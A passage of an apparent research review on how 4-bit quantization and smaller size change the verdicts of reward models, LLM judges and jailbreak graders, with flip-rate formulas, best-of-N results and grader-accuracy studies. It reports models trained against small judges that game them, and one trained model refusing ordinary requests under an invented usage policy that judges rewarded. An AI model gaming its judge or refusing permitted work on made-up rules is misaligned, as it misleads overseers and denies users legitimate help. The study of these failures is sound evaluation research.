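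*Sirius-Tiamat* (Khan and Tiwari, 2026) shows how much a single model's flip rate can depend on its inputs. Khan and Tiwari compressed Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that reads a text and a question and picks one of several named options, which makes it closer in form to a safety classifier than to a judge. Rounding its weights to 4 bits in groups of 32 changed 4.3% of its decisions on questions like those in its training data and 21.4% on public exam questions, where it was close to guessing. Only 4% of the familiar questions had a margin below 1 in log-probability, compared with 59% of the exam questions. An evaluator who measures a judge's flip rate on clear-cut examples should therefore expect more flips on a test full of borderline replies.

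Rounding to 4 bits can flip even verdicts that the 16-bit model was confident about. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) tested two other models that choose among fixed options. For one of them, the 16-bit version was less than 70% confident on 16.3% of the questions, and these questions accounted for 86% to 90% of the flips under two 4-bit formats. But one of those formats also flipped 11 of the 18,125 decisions that the 16-bit version had made with at least 90% confidence.

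That study also gives a reason for caution about the lowest flip rates in the table. Khan and Tiwari report that switching software engines, restarting, and grouping inputs differently changed up to 0.92% of decisions in that study's setting. When they reran uncompressed Laya with different groupings on one machine, none of its 2,294 decisions changed, so this background rate depends on the setup. Some of the 1.1% to 1.6% of verdicts that flipped in Qwen3-8B could come from the software running the model.

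### Why small reward models flip more

Shewale and colleagues call margins below 2σ the *vulnerability window*. Under NF4, 24.9% of comparisons fell inside it for Qwen3-0.6B and 7.0% for Qwen3-8B. These figures come from a larger set of 6,765 comparisons, which combines RewardBench with pairs of maths solutions, one correct and one wrong but persuasive.

Inside the window, about 15% of the small model's verdicts flipped, compared with about 10% of the large model's. The main difference, though, was that the small model had over three times as many of these close calls.

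Between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, the noise σ fell by only about 30%, from 1.31 to 0.92. The ratio of σ to the spread of the model's margins fell much further, from 0.34 to 0.10. Most of the improvement must therefore come from the margins, which more than doubled in spread. The larger model separates good replies from bad ones more decisively, so similar noise reverses fewer of its verdicts.

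The trend is clear within the Qwen3 models, which share a training recipe. It may not hold for the much larger commercial models that many evaluators use as judges, since the largest model in the experiment had 8 billion parameters. Margins also depend on factors other than size. Of two judges with about 7 billion parameters each, one had twice as many verdicts inside the window as the other.

### Where the formula fails

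For reward models, the formula always predicts too many flips. Shewale and colleagues measured σ for Llama-3.2-1B on half of the RewardBench pairs. Using that σ, the formula predicted that NF4 would flip 7.3% of the other half, but only 3.8% flipped. In the 16 cases with NF4 or INT4-RTN, the predicted rate was 1.3 to 2.5 times the observed rate. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* found a similar but smaller effect in ordinary language models, where random noise flipped a median of 14% more word choices than compression that changed the model's probabilities by the same amount.

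Shewale and colleagues do not explain the excess. One possible cause is that the errors are not normally distributed. In all 16 of those cases, the errors left after accounting for any overall scaling and shift of the margins have heavier tails than a normal distribution, with many small errors and a few very large ones. The large errors inflate σ, so it overstates the typical error.

Laplace noise, for example, has a sharper peak and longer tails than normal noise, so it would flip fewer close verdicts than the formula predicts and more of those with wide margins. With the same σ, a verdict with a margin of 1σ would flip 12% of the time instead of 16%, and one with a margin of 4σ would flip 0.17% of the time instead of 0.003%. *When Does Low-Bit Quantization Preserve the Decisions of Vector Search?* (2026), a parallel analysis of search engines, accordingly counts near-ties and the tail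 of large errors separately.

Language models acting as judges also deviate from the formula in the other direction. Shewale and colleagues averaged each judge's margin over both orders of presentation to cancel any preference for the first position. They tested the judges with only two quantization methods, NF4 and INT4-RTN.

| Judge | Quantizer | Accuracy at 16 bits | Margins below 2σ | Predicted flips | Observed flips |
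|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | NF4 | 84.0% | 22.1% | 4.3% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | INT4-RTN | 84.0% | 33.3% | 6.8% | 6.4% |
| Mistral-7B | NF4 | 72.6% | 48.0% | 11.2% | 7.0% |
| Mistral-7B | INT4-RTN | 72.6% | 54.5% | 13.3% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | NF4 | 67.4% | 80.7% | 20.1% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | INT4-RTN | 67.4% | 89.9% | 23.6% | 37.6% |

INT4-RTN changed 190 verdicts by Qwen2.5-7B, the best of the three judges. Of these, 94 changed for the worse and 96 for the better, and accuracy rose by 0.07 points, which matches the central result. INT4-RTN flipped 37.6% of the verdicts by Qwen2.5-3B, the worst judge, where the formula predicts 23.6%. Replacing that judge with a coin toss would have flipped 50%. Some of the judges' flipped verdicts had margins of 3σ to 5σ, at which normal noise would almost never change a verdict.

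At that level of damage, rounding probably can't be treated as a small disturbance to an otherwise intact model. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) reached a similar conclusion after converting image and text classifiers to 8 bits with several tools. Small margins were a very good indicator of which predictions flipped when a conversion preserved accuracy, but were uninformative when it broke the model. Refusals may be another exception. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, which compares quantization with other errors of matched size, cites Razan and Shivam (2026), in which a noise model predicted fewer flips between refusing and complying than occurred.

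Even when the formula gets the total number of flips wrong, the margin helps identify which pairs are more likely to flip. On RewardBench, 93% of the time, a randomly chosen pair that flipped had a smaller margin than a randomly chosen one that did not. Ranking pairs by margin requires neither σ nor the normal distribution. Counting the flips on a few hundred pairs usually gives a better estimate of the total than the formula does.

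The direct evidence on judges comes from six experiments on three models, none with more than about 7 billion parameters. *The Illusion of Equivalency* and Dutta and colleagues studied models that answer test questions, and most of Shewale and colleagues' results concern reward models. The judges in the table compared two replies, whereas many safety judges label one reply at a time. A judge that chooses between "safe" and "unsafe" also has a margin between those two words, so the same reasoning should apply, but these experiments do not test it.

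### Do margins shrink?

A rival account holds that rounding changes margins systematically. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama make this case in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them* (2026). As Khan and Tiwari summarize it, the margin after rounding is roughly a linear function of the margin before,

$$\tilde{m} \approx c\,m + b,$$

with *c* usually below 1, and this line predicts the flip rates of 16 language models. An earlier hint of the same effect came from Proskurina, Brun and colleagues, in *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?*, who found that rounding with GPTQ to 4 bits made language models less confident in the true answers.

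Shrinkage cannot flip a verdict by itself, since multiplying a margin by a positive number leaves its sign alone. It needs help from the offset *b* or from noise. With noise η of standard deviation σ<sub>η</sub> added to the line, a verdict with a positive margin flips with probability

$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{c\,m+b}{\sigma_\eta}\right).$$

With a margin of 1.0, noise of 0.5 and no offset or shrinkage, the chance of a flip is Φ(−2), or 2.3%. If rounding also shrinks the margin to 0.62, the chance rises to Φ(−1.24), or 11%.

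Shewale and colleagues found that margins shrank mostly when small models were coarsely rounded. On their maths comparisons, INT4-RTN reduced margins by an average of about 41% for Qwen3-0.6B, 17% for Llama-3.2-1B and 3% for Qwen3-8B. NF4 changed margins by less than 10% in either direction.

They then tested whether accounting for the shrinkage helps predict flips. They fitted *c*, *b* and the noise on half the comparisons and predicted flips in the other half. The fuller formula beat the plain one in 17 of 30 cases, little better than chance, and did worse than the plain one in five of the eight INT4-RTN cases, where shrinkage should matter most. For Qwen3-0.6B under INT4-RTN, 171 right verdicts became wrong, while the plain formula predicted 216 and the fuller one 268.

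Khan and Tiwari found no real shrinkage in Laya. From 8 bits down to 3, the fitted *c* stayed between 0.95 and 1.01, while the offset fell from −0.02 to −1.23 and the scatter around the line grew. They interpret this as a downward shift in the preferred option's lead. Noise may account for part of the shift, because they measured the lead over whichever other option scored highest after rounding, and with several competitors, noise will usually push at least one of them up.

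So the evidence suggests that coarse rounding does cause shrinkage in some small models, but gives little reason to think that shrinkage explains which verdicts flip. An evaluator who counts only wins by more than a fixed number of points would still count fewer after shrinkage, even if no verdict had flipped. An offset would be worse for a judge that labels single replies, because it would push all of them towards "safe" or all towards "unsafe" and bias the reported rate.

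### When a verdict cannot flip

If the margin is wide enough, rounding cannot change the verdict. Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues (2026), in *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It*, state this guarantee for search systems, which score documents against a query and return the best match. Let ε<sub>max</sub> be the largest amount by which rounding changes any score. Rounding can lower the leader's score by at most ε<sub>max</sub> and raise a challenger's by at most the same amount, so the gap can shrink by at most 2ε<sub>max</sub>. A top choice that leads by at least that much can't be overtaken. If the lead is smaller, some combination of errors within the limit would reverse the order. Zhou and colleagues note that this condition was already known, and their contribution is to measure how often real models meet it.

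The same reasoning applies to a reward model that scores two replies. If rounding never moves a score by more than 0.3, it can narrow the gap between the replies by at most 0.6, so a lead of 0.7 is safe. If it can move a score by 0.4, the gap can narrow by 0.8 and the verdict might flip. This threshold of twice the largest change in a single score is different from the 2σ that bounds the vulnerability window. There, σ is the typical change in the difference between two scores, and a verdict with a margin of exactly 2σ still has a 2.3% chance of flipping under the normal model.

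Whether models meet the condition depends heavily on the task. Zhou and colleagues tested the same image models, with the same 4-bit rounding, on classification and search. For the larger model, rounding changed the top answer for 2.9% of images in classification and 42.1% of queries in search. They attribute the difference to training. A classifier learns to score every wrong class below the right one, while a search model learns from a sample of wrong documents, and nothing forces a gap between the best match and the second best. Reward models also learn from selected pairs of replies, so they may have the same weakness with close alternatives, although Zhou and colleagues did not test any.

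The guarantee is also stricter than necessary. If rounding raises both scores by 0.5, the verdict doesn't change, but ε<sub>max</sub> is at least 0.5, so the condition requires a lead of at least 1.0. When Zhou and colleagues based their acceptance threshold on 2ε<sub>max</sub>, no search queries passed. They therefore based it on the largest change in the difference between the winner's score and any other score, which ignores shifts that all the scores share.

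## Quantized and small reward models when scores select outputs

Developers often use a reward model to choose which reply a user sees. In *best-of-N selection*, a language model writes N candidate replies to the same prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the system returns the highest-scoring reply.

Small scoring errors matter more when choosing the best of many candidates than when comparing two, because the top candidates tend to have similar scores. If scores follow a normal distribution, the better of two candidates leads by 1.13 standard deviations on average, but the best of 64 leads the runner-up by only 0.38. Rounding can therefore easily change which candidate wins, even if it would rarely reverse the order of two randomly chosen candidates.

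Taking the maximum also favours candidates that the reward model overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work this out for a score *y* that is the sum of a reply's true quality *x* and independent noise *z*. If both are normal with a mean of zero, the expected true quality of a reply with score *y* is

$$E[x \mid y] = y \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)+\mathrm{Var}(z)}.$$

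Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the noise in the scores has a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest-scoring of 64 candidates then has an average score of 2.6 but an average true quality of 2.1, compared with 2.3 under a perfect reward model. If rounding raises the noise to 0.6, the winner's average score rises to 2.7 and its average true quality falls to 2.0, so a developer who watches only the scores would think selection had improved. The extra noise lowers true quality more than twice as much with 64 candidates as with 4.

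Scoring errors don't affect which candidate is selected if they leave the candidates in the same order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all outputs correctly is always optimal for best-of-N selection, though not always for training.

### Choosing among 64 solutions

Shewale and colleagues tested how often rounding changes which solution a reward model selects. They took 500 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 500 from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and sampled 64 solutions for each problem. The 16-bit and 4-bit versions of the reward model chose from the same 64 solutions, and a program checked the final answers.

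They looked most closely at Llama-3.2-1B under NF4, which lost only 0.03 points of accuracy on RewardBench. The NF4 and 16-bit versions chose different solutions on 50.3% of the problems. Some of these disagreements were ties, because 16-bit scores are coarse enough for several candidates to share the top score. Excluding ties, the versions disagreed about the best candidate on 34.5% of problems. But 90.7% of all switches led to a solution with the same final answer, so the answer changed on only 4.5% of problems.

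The other five combinations of model and quantizer gave similar results:

| Reward model and quantizer | RewardBench verdicts flipped | Different unique best candidate | Different final answer | 16-bit accuracy minus 4-bit accuracy, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM gemma2-2B, NF4 | 2.95% | 14.6% | 2.6% | −0.1 (−0.8 to 0.7) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, NF4 | 3.99% | 34.5% | 4.5% | 0.8 (−0.1 to 1.7) |
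| GRM gemma2-2B, INT4-RTN | 4.99% | 22.1% | 4.2% | 0.4 (−0.5 to 1.4) |
| Qwen3-0.6B, NF4 | 6.83% | 47.7% | 7.1% | 0.9 (−0.3 to 2.2) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | 9.18% | 42.7% | 6.6% | 0.7 (−0.5 to 1.9) |
| Qwen3-0.6B, INT4-RTN | 12.33% | 65.7% | 9.6% | 1.2 (−0.4 to 2.8) |

In every case, the chosen solution changed at least five times as often as the final answer. None of the six accuracy differences is clearly different from zero, although five favour the 16-bit version. Shewale and colleagues also ran the test with fewer candidates. Across all the tests, four of the 24 intervals excluded zero, all favouring the 16-bit version, by 0.33 to 1.03 points. Rounding probably reduces accuracy slightly, and for Qwen3-0.6B under INT4-RTN the data are consistent with a loss of almost 3 points.

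Shewale and colleagues recommend screening quantized reward models by churn, the share of verdicts that flip, because its ranking matched the changes in selection more closely than benchmark accuracy's did (a rank correlation of 0.89 against 0.77). The evidence is thin, since there are only six cases and the two measures order them identically except for swapping the two at the top of the table.

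### Persuasive wrong answers

Rounding did little harm when reward models chose among sampled solutions, which are not written to deceive. To make the task harder, Shewale and colleagues paired each of 1,260 problems with one correct solution and three wrong ones that a 7-billion-parameter model had written to be persuasive. A reward model is fooled if it gives a wrong solution the highest score. A flip is harmful if only the 4-bit version is fooled, and helpful if only the 16-bit version is.

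INT4-RTN made the four smaller Skywork models, with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, easier to fool. It caused 146 harmful flips and 54 helpful ones, a difference of 92 (95% interval 63 to 122). Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B account for 81 of the 92. Qwen3-0.6B was fooled on 5.9% of problems at 16 bits and 10.5% at 4 bits.

Other models and quantizers gave different results, including some in the opposite direction:

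| Measuring model | NF4, harmful to helpful | INT4-RTN, harmful to helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Four smaller Skywork models | 73 to 35 | 146 to 54 |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 6 to 5 | 10 to 7 |
| Two GRM models | 13 to 41 | 51 to 31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B as a judge | 73 to 35 | 64 to 44 |
| Mistral-7B as a judge | 61 to 125 | 66 to 140 |

The rows for the two judges count pairs of solutions, and the other rows count problems. NF4 made the Skywork models easier to fool and the GRM models harder to fool. The two judges are about the same size, but each quantizer had opposite effects on them.

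As on RewardBench, wrong choices flip more readily than right ones, but right choices are far more common, so harmful flips often outnumber helpful ones. At 16 bits, Qwen3-0.6B chose correctly on 1,186 problems and incorrectly on 74. INT4-RTN quantization made 71 of the right choices (6%) wrong and 13 of the wrong choices (18%) right.

Quantization can also correct more choices than it spoils. At 16 bits, GRM gemma2-2B chose wrongly on 201 problems and correctly on 1,059. NF4 corrected 26 of the wrong choices (13%) and spoiled 6 of the right ones (0.6%). Wrong choices were 23 times as likely to be corrected as right ones were to be spoiled, which more than offset right choices being five times as common.

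An evaluator therefore has to measure the direction of the effect for each model and quantizer. Shewale and colleagues tried to predict it from the average change in margins on RewardBench. Their method predicted harm in all 19 cases and was right in 15, so it did no better than always guessing harm.

They also expected a stronger adversary to do more damage, but it did less. When a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the wrong solutions and they kept only the most attractive ones, no reward model showed a significant effect. They attribute this to the wrong solutions often beating the correct one even at 16 bits, which leaves fewer correct choices for rounding to overturn.

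### Re-scoring the close calls

If rounding mostly changes close decisions, a developer can use a better model for only those. Shewale and colleagues tested this with 32 candidates per problem. Qwen3-0.6B, quantized with INT4-RTN, scored all 32. The 16-bit Qwen3-8B then re-scored the top-scoring candidate and any others within half a σ of it, where σ is the typical change that rounding makes to a margin.

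| Scoring method | Accuracy of the chosen solutions |
|---|---|
| 0.6B model at 4 bits | 80.0% |
| 0.6B model at 16 bits | 81.0% |
| 0.6B model at 4 bits, with close calls re-scored by the 8B model | 81.5% |
| 8B model for every candidate | 81.8% |

The large model re-scored 25.3% of the comparisons, or about nine candidates per problem including the leader. This closed 84% of the accuracy gap between the small 4-bit model and the large one, using an estimated 52% less compute than scoring everything with the large model. The estimate comes from measured scoring speeds, and nobody timed the complete system.

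A simpler rule, in which the large model re-scores a fixed number of top candidates, works at least as well. With the same total budget, its accuracy is 0.35 points higher (interval 0.00 to 0.71). This rule does not require σ, so the noise model adds nothing useful here.

The experiment also separates the effect of rounding from that of size. Moving from the 4-bit to the 16-bit version of the small model gained 0.99 points (interval 0.07 to 1.96). Moving from the 16-bit small model to the 8-billion-parameter model gained another 0.74 (interval −0.21 to 1.73). The intervals overlap too much to say whether rounding or size matters more.

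In this setup, the small model scored candidates equally fast at 4 and 16 bits, so a developer with enough memory for the 16-bit version could get more than half of the improvement without increasing scoring time.

### Larger judges as selectors

A benchmark of single comparisons can understate what a developer loses by choosing a smaller judge. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, introduced a benchmark called JETTS, which tests judges on selection directly. A language model writes ten replies to a prompt: its default reply, for which it always takes the likeliest next word, and nine random samples. The judge picks one, and its *normalized helpfulness* is

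$$h = \frac{p_{\text{judge}} - p_{\text{default}}}{p_{\text{best}} - p_{\text{default}}},$$

where the three *p*'s are the performance of the judge's picks, of the default replies, and of the best available replies. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that does worse than the default scores below 0.

The 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of a judge called Skywork-Critic are only about 4 points apart on RewardBench. On JETTS, where a judge selects from ten replies, they achieved 0.039 and 0.177 of the possible improvement over the default replies. If the default replies are right 60% of the time and perfect selection would reach 80%, the small judge raises accuracy to 60.8% and the large one to 63.5%. Zhou, Xu and colleagues suggest that RewardBench is easier because its paired replies come from different models, so a judge can often identify the better one by its style. In JETTS,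 all ten replies come from the same model.

Small judges did particularly badly at choosing among a much larger model's solutions. On mathematics, judges with about a tenth as many parameters as the model they judged picked solutions that were, on average, worse than the default replies.

Benchmark accuracy is still useful for telling good reward models from bad ones. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had 113 reward models choose among 16 candidates on seven tests, and the models' average results correlated at 0.87 with their benchmark scores. But these models varied widely in quality, so the correlation does not imply that a half-point change after quantization is meaningful.

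### Training against a small judge

Selection can only exploit errors on replies that the model happens to write. Training can steer a model towards new replies that its judge overrates. Gao and colleagues studied both in 2022, with a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgment and smaller "proxy" models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on its labels. For best-of-N selection, the true score followed

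$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}}.$$

Here *d* measures how far selection has moved the replies from the model's usual output. The true score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and then falls, while the proxy's score keeps rising. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true score is highest with about 150 candidates, and using 60,000 would lose a third of the gain. In the experiments, α and β changed smoothly with the proxy's size, and larger proxies gave better true scores.

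Gao and colleagues point out that independent, normally distributed noise cannot cause this decline. Such noise makes selection less effective, but a higher score still means a better reply on average. The proxies must therefore have had other errors, such as systematically scoring some bad replies too high. Rounding errors have heavier tails than a normal distribution, so quantized reward models may also show such a decline.

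Two experiments from 2026 tested the effect of judge size in training. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained small language models on GSM8K and rewarded answers that a fixed judge accepted as correct. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, the smallest model's acceptance rate rose from 68% to 100%, while its accuracy fell from 33% to 9%. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, the acceptance rate rose from 47% to 58% and accuracy ended where it had started.

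Across model families, however, size was a poor predictor of how much more often a judge accepted wrong answers late in training. Wang measured this increase as a share of the largest possible increase and found 37% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, 67% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge, and 85% for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 judge. Each figure comes from only four training runs.

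*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b, a 120-billion-parameter model, as the reference judge and trained smaller judges on its scores. Among judges that answered without reasoning first, the larger ones delayed the decline in the reference judge's scores, but none prevented it, not even the largest, which had 14 billion parameters.

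A 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before answering seemed to do much better, although it agreed slightly less with the reference judge on a fixed test set. The reference judge's scores for models trained with it rose throughout training. But when the researchers read the replies of one of these models, they found that both judges had given high scores to replies that refused ordinary requests, cited an invented usage policy against them, and praised the refusal.

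None of these training experiments compared a judge with its own quantized version, so they are evidence about size and not about rounding.

### From mathematics to harmlessness

Mathematics is a convenient test because a program can check the answers, so we don't have to trust another judge. However, some changes that look harmless in mathematics might matter elsewhere. Two solutions that both end in 42 count as equivalent even if their wording differs, but two replies to a question about poisons may share a conclusion while only one gives a dose.

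Selecting a reply could also be easier for harmful requests than for mathematics. If 63 of 64 candidates are refusals, rounding can reorder the refusals harmlessly and matters only if the remaining reply gets the highest score. How often this happens depends on the gap between the reward model's scores for refusals and harmful replies, and the mathematics experiments cannot show that gap. Shewale and colleagues ran best-of-N selection only on mathematics, and none of Malik and colleagues' seven selection tests measures harmlessness.

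Some evidence suggests that smaller reward models lose more accuracy on safety than on mathematics. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports the Skywork models' scores on RewardBench 2, where a reward model has to find the one right reply among four. The Qwen3 version with 8 billion parameters scored 77.0% on mathematics and 94.0% on safety, while the version with 0.6 billion scored 71.6% and 84.4%. The smaller model made about 2.6 times as many errors as the larger one on safety, but only 1.2 times as many on mathematics. The mathematics figure is rough because the drop was ten questions out of 183.

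These results are for 16-bit models of different sizes. We don't know whether 4-bit rounding also does more damage on safety. Its effect on persuasive mathematics is a poor basis for a guess, because the direction of that effect differs between models on the same problems.

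## Smaller graders in safety benchmarks

Researchers who study jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a chatbot comply with a harmful request, often use one of two graders. The classifier released with HarmBench is a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, while the StrongREJECT grader is a Gemma model with 2 billion. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ran both on the same 5,269,564 replies from 25 chatbots under 10 kinds of attack.

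### Two graders on the same replies

StrongREJECT gives each reply a score from 0 to 1, and Beyer and colleagues counted anything above 0.5 as a successful attack. The HarmBench classifier gives a yes-or-no result. StrongREJECT produced lower success rates, as expected from its stricter definition of success. The gap between the graders was uneven, so comparisons between chatbots depend on which grader is used. The gap reached 25 percentage points for particular attacks and 24 for particular chatbots, and it varied even among four chatbots that all derive from Mistral 7B.

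An uneven gap, like any differential error, can reverse a ranking. Beyer and colleagues warn of this and report uneven gaps, but they do not report a count of reversals.

Their comparison can't show which grader is better because it has no human labels. They argue that where the two disagree, at least one must be wrong, but that holds only if both apply the same definition of harm. A reply that complies but gives useless instructions might count as a success under a loose definition but not under a strict one, so two graders using different definitions could disagree and both be right by their own standards.

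The way the experiment counted successes also magnifies small differences between graders. Many attacks try a request again and again, and succeed if the grader flags any one of the replies. If a grader wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in *k* attempts is

$$1-(1-f)^k.$$

If errors are independent, a grader with a 1% false-alarm rate has a 63% chance of recording at least one false success in 100 failed attempts, and a grader with a 2% rate has an 87% chance. An evaluator who checked the two graders' accuracy on single replies would hardly notice the difference. In practice, a grader tends to repeat its mistakes on similar replies, so the chance of a false success grows more slowly with the number of attempts. But false alarms still favour an attack that makes many attempts over one that makes a single attempt,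 and Beyer and colleagues recommend taking the false-alarm rate into account when comparing the two.

Beyer and colleagues also found that a published difference between two models was no longer statistically significant with human labels. In 2024, Guan and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. Beyer and colleagues estimated from a chart of the automated results that o1 responded safely to 87.5% and Claude to 78.9%, a gap that chance would rarely produce (*p* ≈ 0.004). With human labels, the figures were 92% and 90%, a gap that chance could easily produce (*p* ≈ 0.38). The automated grader had underrated Claude by 11.1 points and o1 by 4.5.

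This is differential error in a real comparison of Claude and o1. The human figures are consistent with anything from a Claude lead of about 2.5 points to an o1 lead of about 6.5, so they do not prove that the models are equally safe, but they do rule out the 8.6-point lead that the automated grader reported. However, this test did not examine the effect of grader size.

### What people found among the flagged replies

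*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides human labels for replies that StrongREJECT flagged. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four chatbots, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 HarmBench requests. People then labelled 6,642 of the replies that StrongREJECT scored above 0.5. The researchers labelled 2,370, and annotators they hired, who had passed a short quiz, labelled the other 4,272. They rated each reply from 1 for an outright refusal to 5 for full compliance, and 3 or more counted as harmful, even if the instructions would not have worked.

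People rated only 1,437 (22%) of these replies harmful, so by their standard almost four out of five of the small grader's flags were false alarms. (The paper attaches its percentages to the wrong counts.) The 22% depends on the mix of attacks and chatbots, so it is not StrongREJECT's precision in general. But StrongREJECT was the stricter grader in the comparison by Beyer and colleagues, so the HarmBench classifier's higher success rates may well be even less accurate on attacks like these.

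The researchers then tested four other graders: the HarmBench classifier, Aegis-Guard, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. They used 2,746 of the labelled replies, half of them harmful for every combination of attack and chatbot, so random guessing would score 50%. For unmodified harmful requests, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of the replies from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. On average across graders, replies from the smaller chatbots were slightly harder to judge.

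A different threshold would not have fixed this. When JailJudge scored Llama's replies, the chance that a random harmful reply scored higher than a random harmless one ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, and guessing would give 0.5.

These results seem to conflict with *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, in which a dedicated classifier caught almost every harmful reply. Much of the difference probably comes from how *A Coin Flip for Safety* selected its replies. StrongREJECT had already removed the plain refusals, which any grader gets right, and kept the truly harmful replies along with others that at least one grader had misjudged. If 900 of 1,000 replies are plain refusals and the other 100 pass this screen, a grader that gets all the refusals and 55 of the other replies right has an accuracy of 95.5%, even though it is close to guessing on the 100 replies where its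 verdict matters.

Nobody labelled the replies that StrongREJECT passed, so we don't know how many harmful ones it missed.

The false alarms changed at least one conclusion about which attack works best. The researchers corrected each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the grader's precision, the share of flags that people confirmed. In one case, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest after correction. That attack relies on repetition more than the others do, with up to 10,000 attempts per request.

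The correction may understate that attack's success rate. If a request produced several flagged replies, the chance that at least one is truly harmful is higher than the precision of a single flag. At a precision of 22%, five independent flags would include a harmful reply 71% of the time. The researchers therefore advise collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. The correction also doesn't account for harmful replies that the grader missed, and the number of these may differ between attacks.

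Using more graders did not solve the problem, because the graders made the same mistakes. For some requests, they agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. One grader was right on 54% of replies overall, but on only 17% of the replies that the other three all misjudged. So when a small grader agrees with a large one, both may be making the same error.

A larger grader would not necessarily have helped either. The 13-billion-parameter classifier, which an evaluator might have chosen as the safer alternative to StrongREJECT, scored 45%.

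### How accuracy changes with size

The Qwen3 models come closer to isolating size, because they belong to one family. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) used the versions with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as judges on RewardBench. The judge had to pick the better of two replies, and it saw every pair in both orders. Here is its accuracy on the safety pairs with different prompts, where 50% is again a coin toss:

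| Prompt | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 47.8% | 71.6% | 84.2% |
| With seven worked examples | 58.0% | 79.8% | 91.7% |
| With a written safety rubric | 44.0% | 84.5% | 95.3% |
| With reasoning before the verdict | 48.1% | 71.7% | 87.7% |

The smallest judge is close to useless on safety and on a set of difficult chat comparisons. It never exceeds 50% on the chat comparisons, whichever prompt is used. On safety, it reaches 56% to 58% when the prompt includes worked examples, although the researchers conclude that it fails to exceed 50% there too.

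The table also shows how much the prompt matters. With the rubric, the 1.7-billion-parameter judge does as well as the 4-billion-parameter judge with plain instructions, though it uses about a quarter more computation than it does with plain instructions. The rubric defines a proper refusal, penalizes replies that hedge or amplify harmful content, and covers needless refusals of harmless requests. It raises the scores of the two larger judges by 11 to 13 points and lowers the smallest judge's score by 4 points. Comparing the judges with only one of these prompts would give a misleading idea of how much their performance differs.

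Training can matter even more. The smallest Skywork reward model also starts from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, yet it scored 84.4% on safety in RewardBench 2. The two scores aren't directly comparable because they come from different benchmarks. But a model of this size can clearly learn to tell safe replies from unsafe ones through training, even if it can't do so from written instructions.

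Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, looked for the size at which general chat models become reliable judges. They tested 37 models with up to five prompts on 534 items, mostly prompt-and-reply pairs. The judges had to detect things like harmful advice, personal information, malicious code and successful jailbreaks, and one person supplied all the correct labels. GPT-4o did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. Biskupski and Kleber report that several open models with 32 billion parameters or more agreed strongly with the human labels, as did a few smaller ones such as the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

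That finding is weaker than a threshold at 32 billion parameters. Only five of the open chat models they tested had at least 32 billion, and three of those, Qwen2.5 32B, QwQ 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, reached the final round. Mixtral 8x7B, with 46.7 billion parameters, was not accurate enough, and the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 was eliminated because it was slow without being more accurate. Five open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters also reached the final round.

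The selection rule required an F1 score of 0.85 from models with up to 9 billion parameters and more than 0.9 from larger ones. Because the thresholds differed, the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 may have been more accurate than the 9-billion-parameter version, even though the larger one failed and the smaller one passed.

Small judges also failed in a way that an accuracy score can hide. With the longest prompt, models up to 32 billion parameters often garbled the required output format on the jailbreak items, leaving only 74% to 85% of their answers usable. Biskupski and Kleber weighted their averages by the number of usable answers, so a missing verdict reduces an item's influence without counting as an error. An evaluator who discards unusable verdicts could lose many of the hardest replies without noticing. The percentages are rough because the jailbreak set had only 34 items.

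Large models fail to return some verdicts for another reason. Llama 3.3 70B and, less often, GPT-4o refused to judge some harmful material. Content filters blocked so many requests to OpenAI's o1, o1-mini and o3-mini that Biskupski and Kleber had to exclude all three.

Repeating the test does not reveal which judges are accurate, because a small judge can make the same mistake every time. When each of the 12 finalists judged everything five times, every combination of model and prompt agreed with itself at least 95.5% of the time, and Gemma 2 9B was more consistent than GPT-4o.

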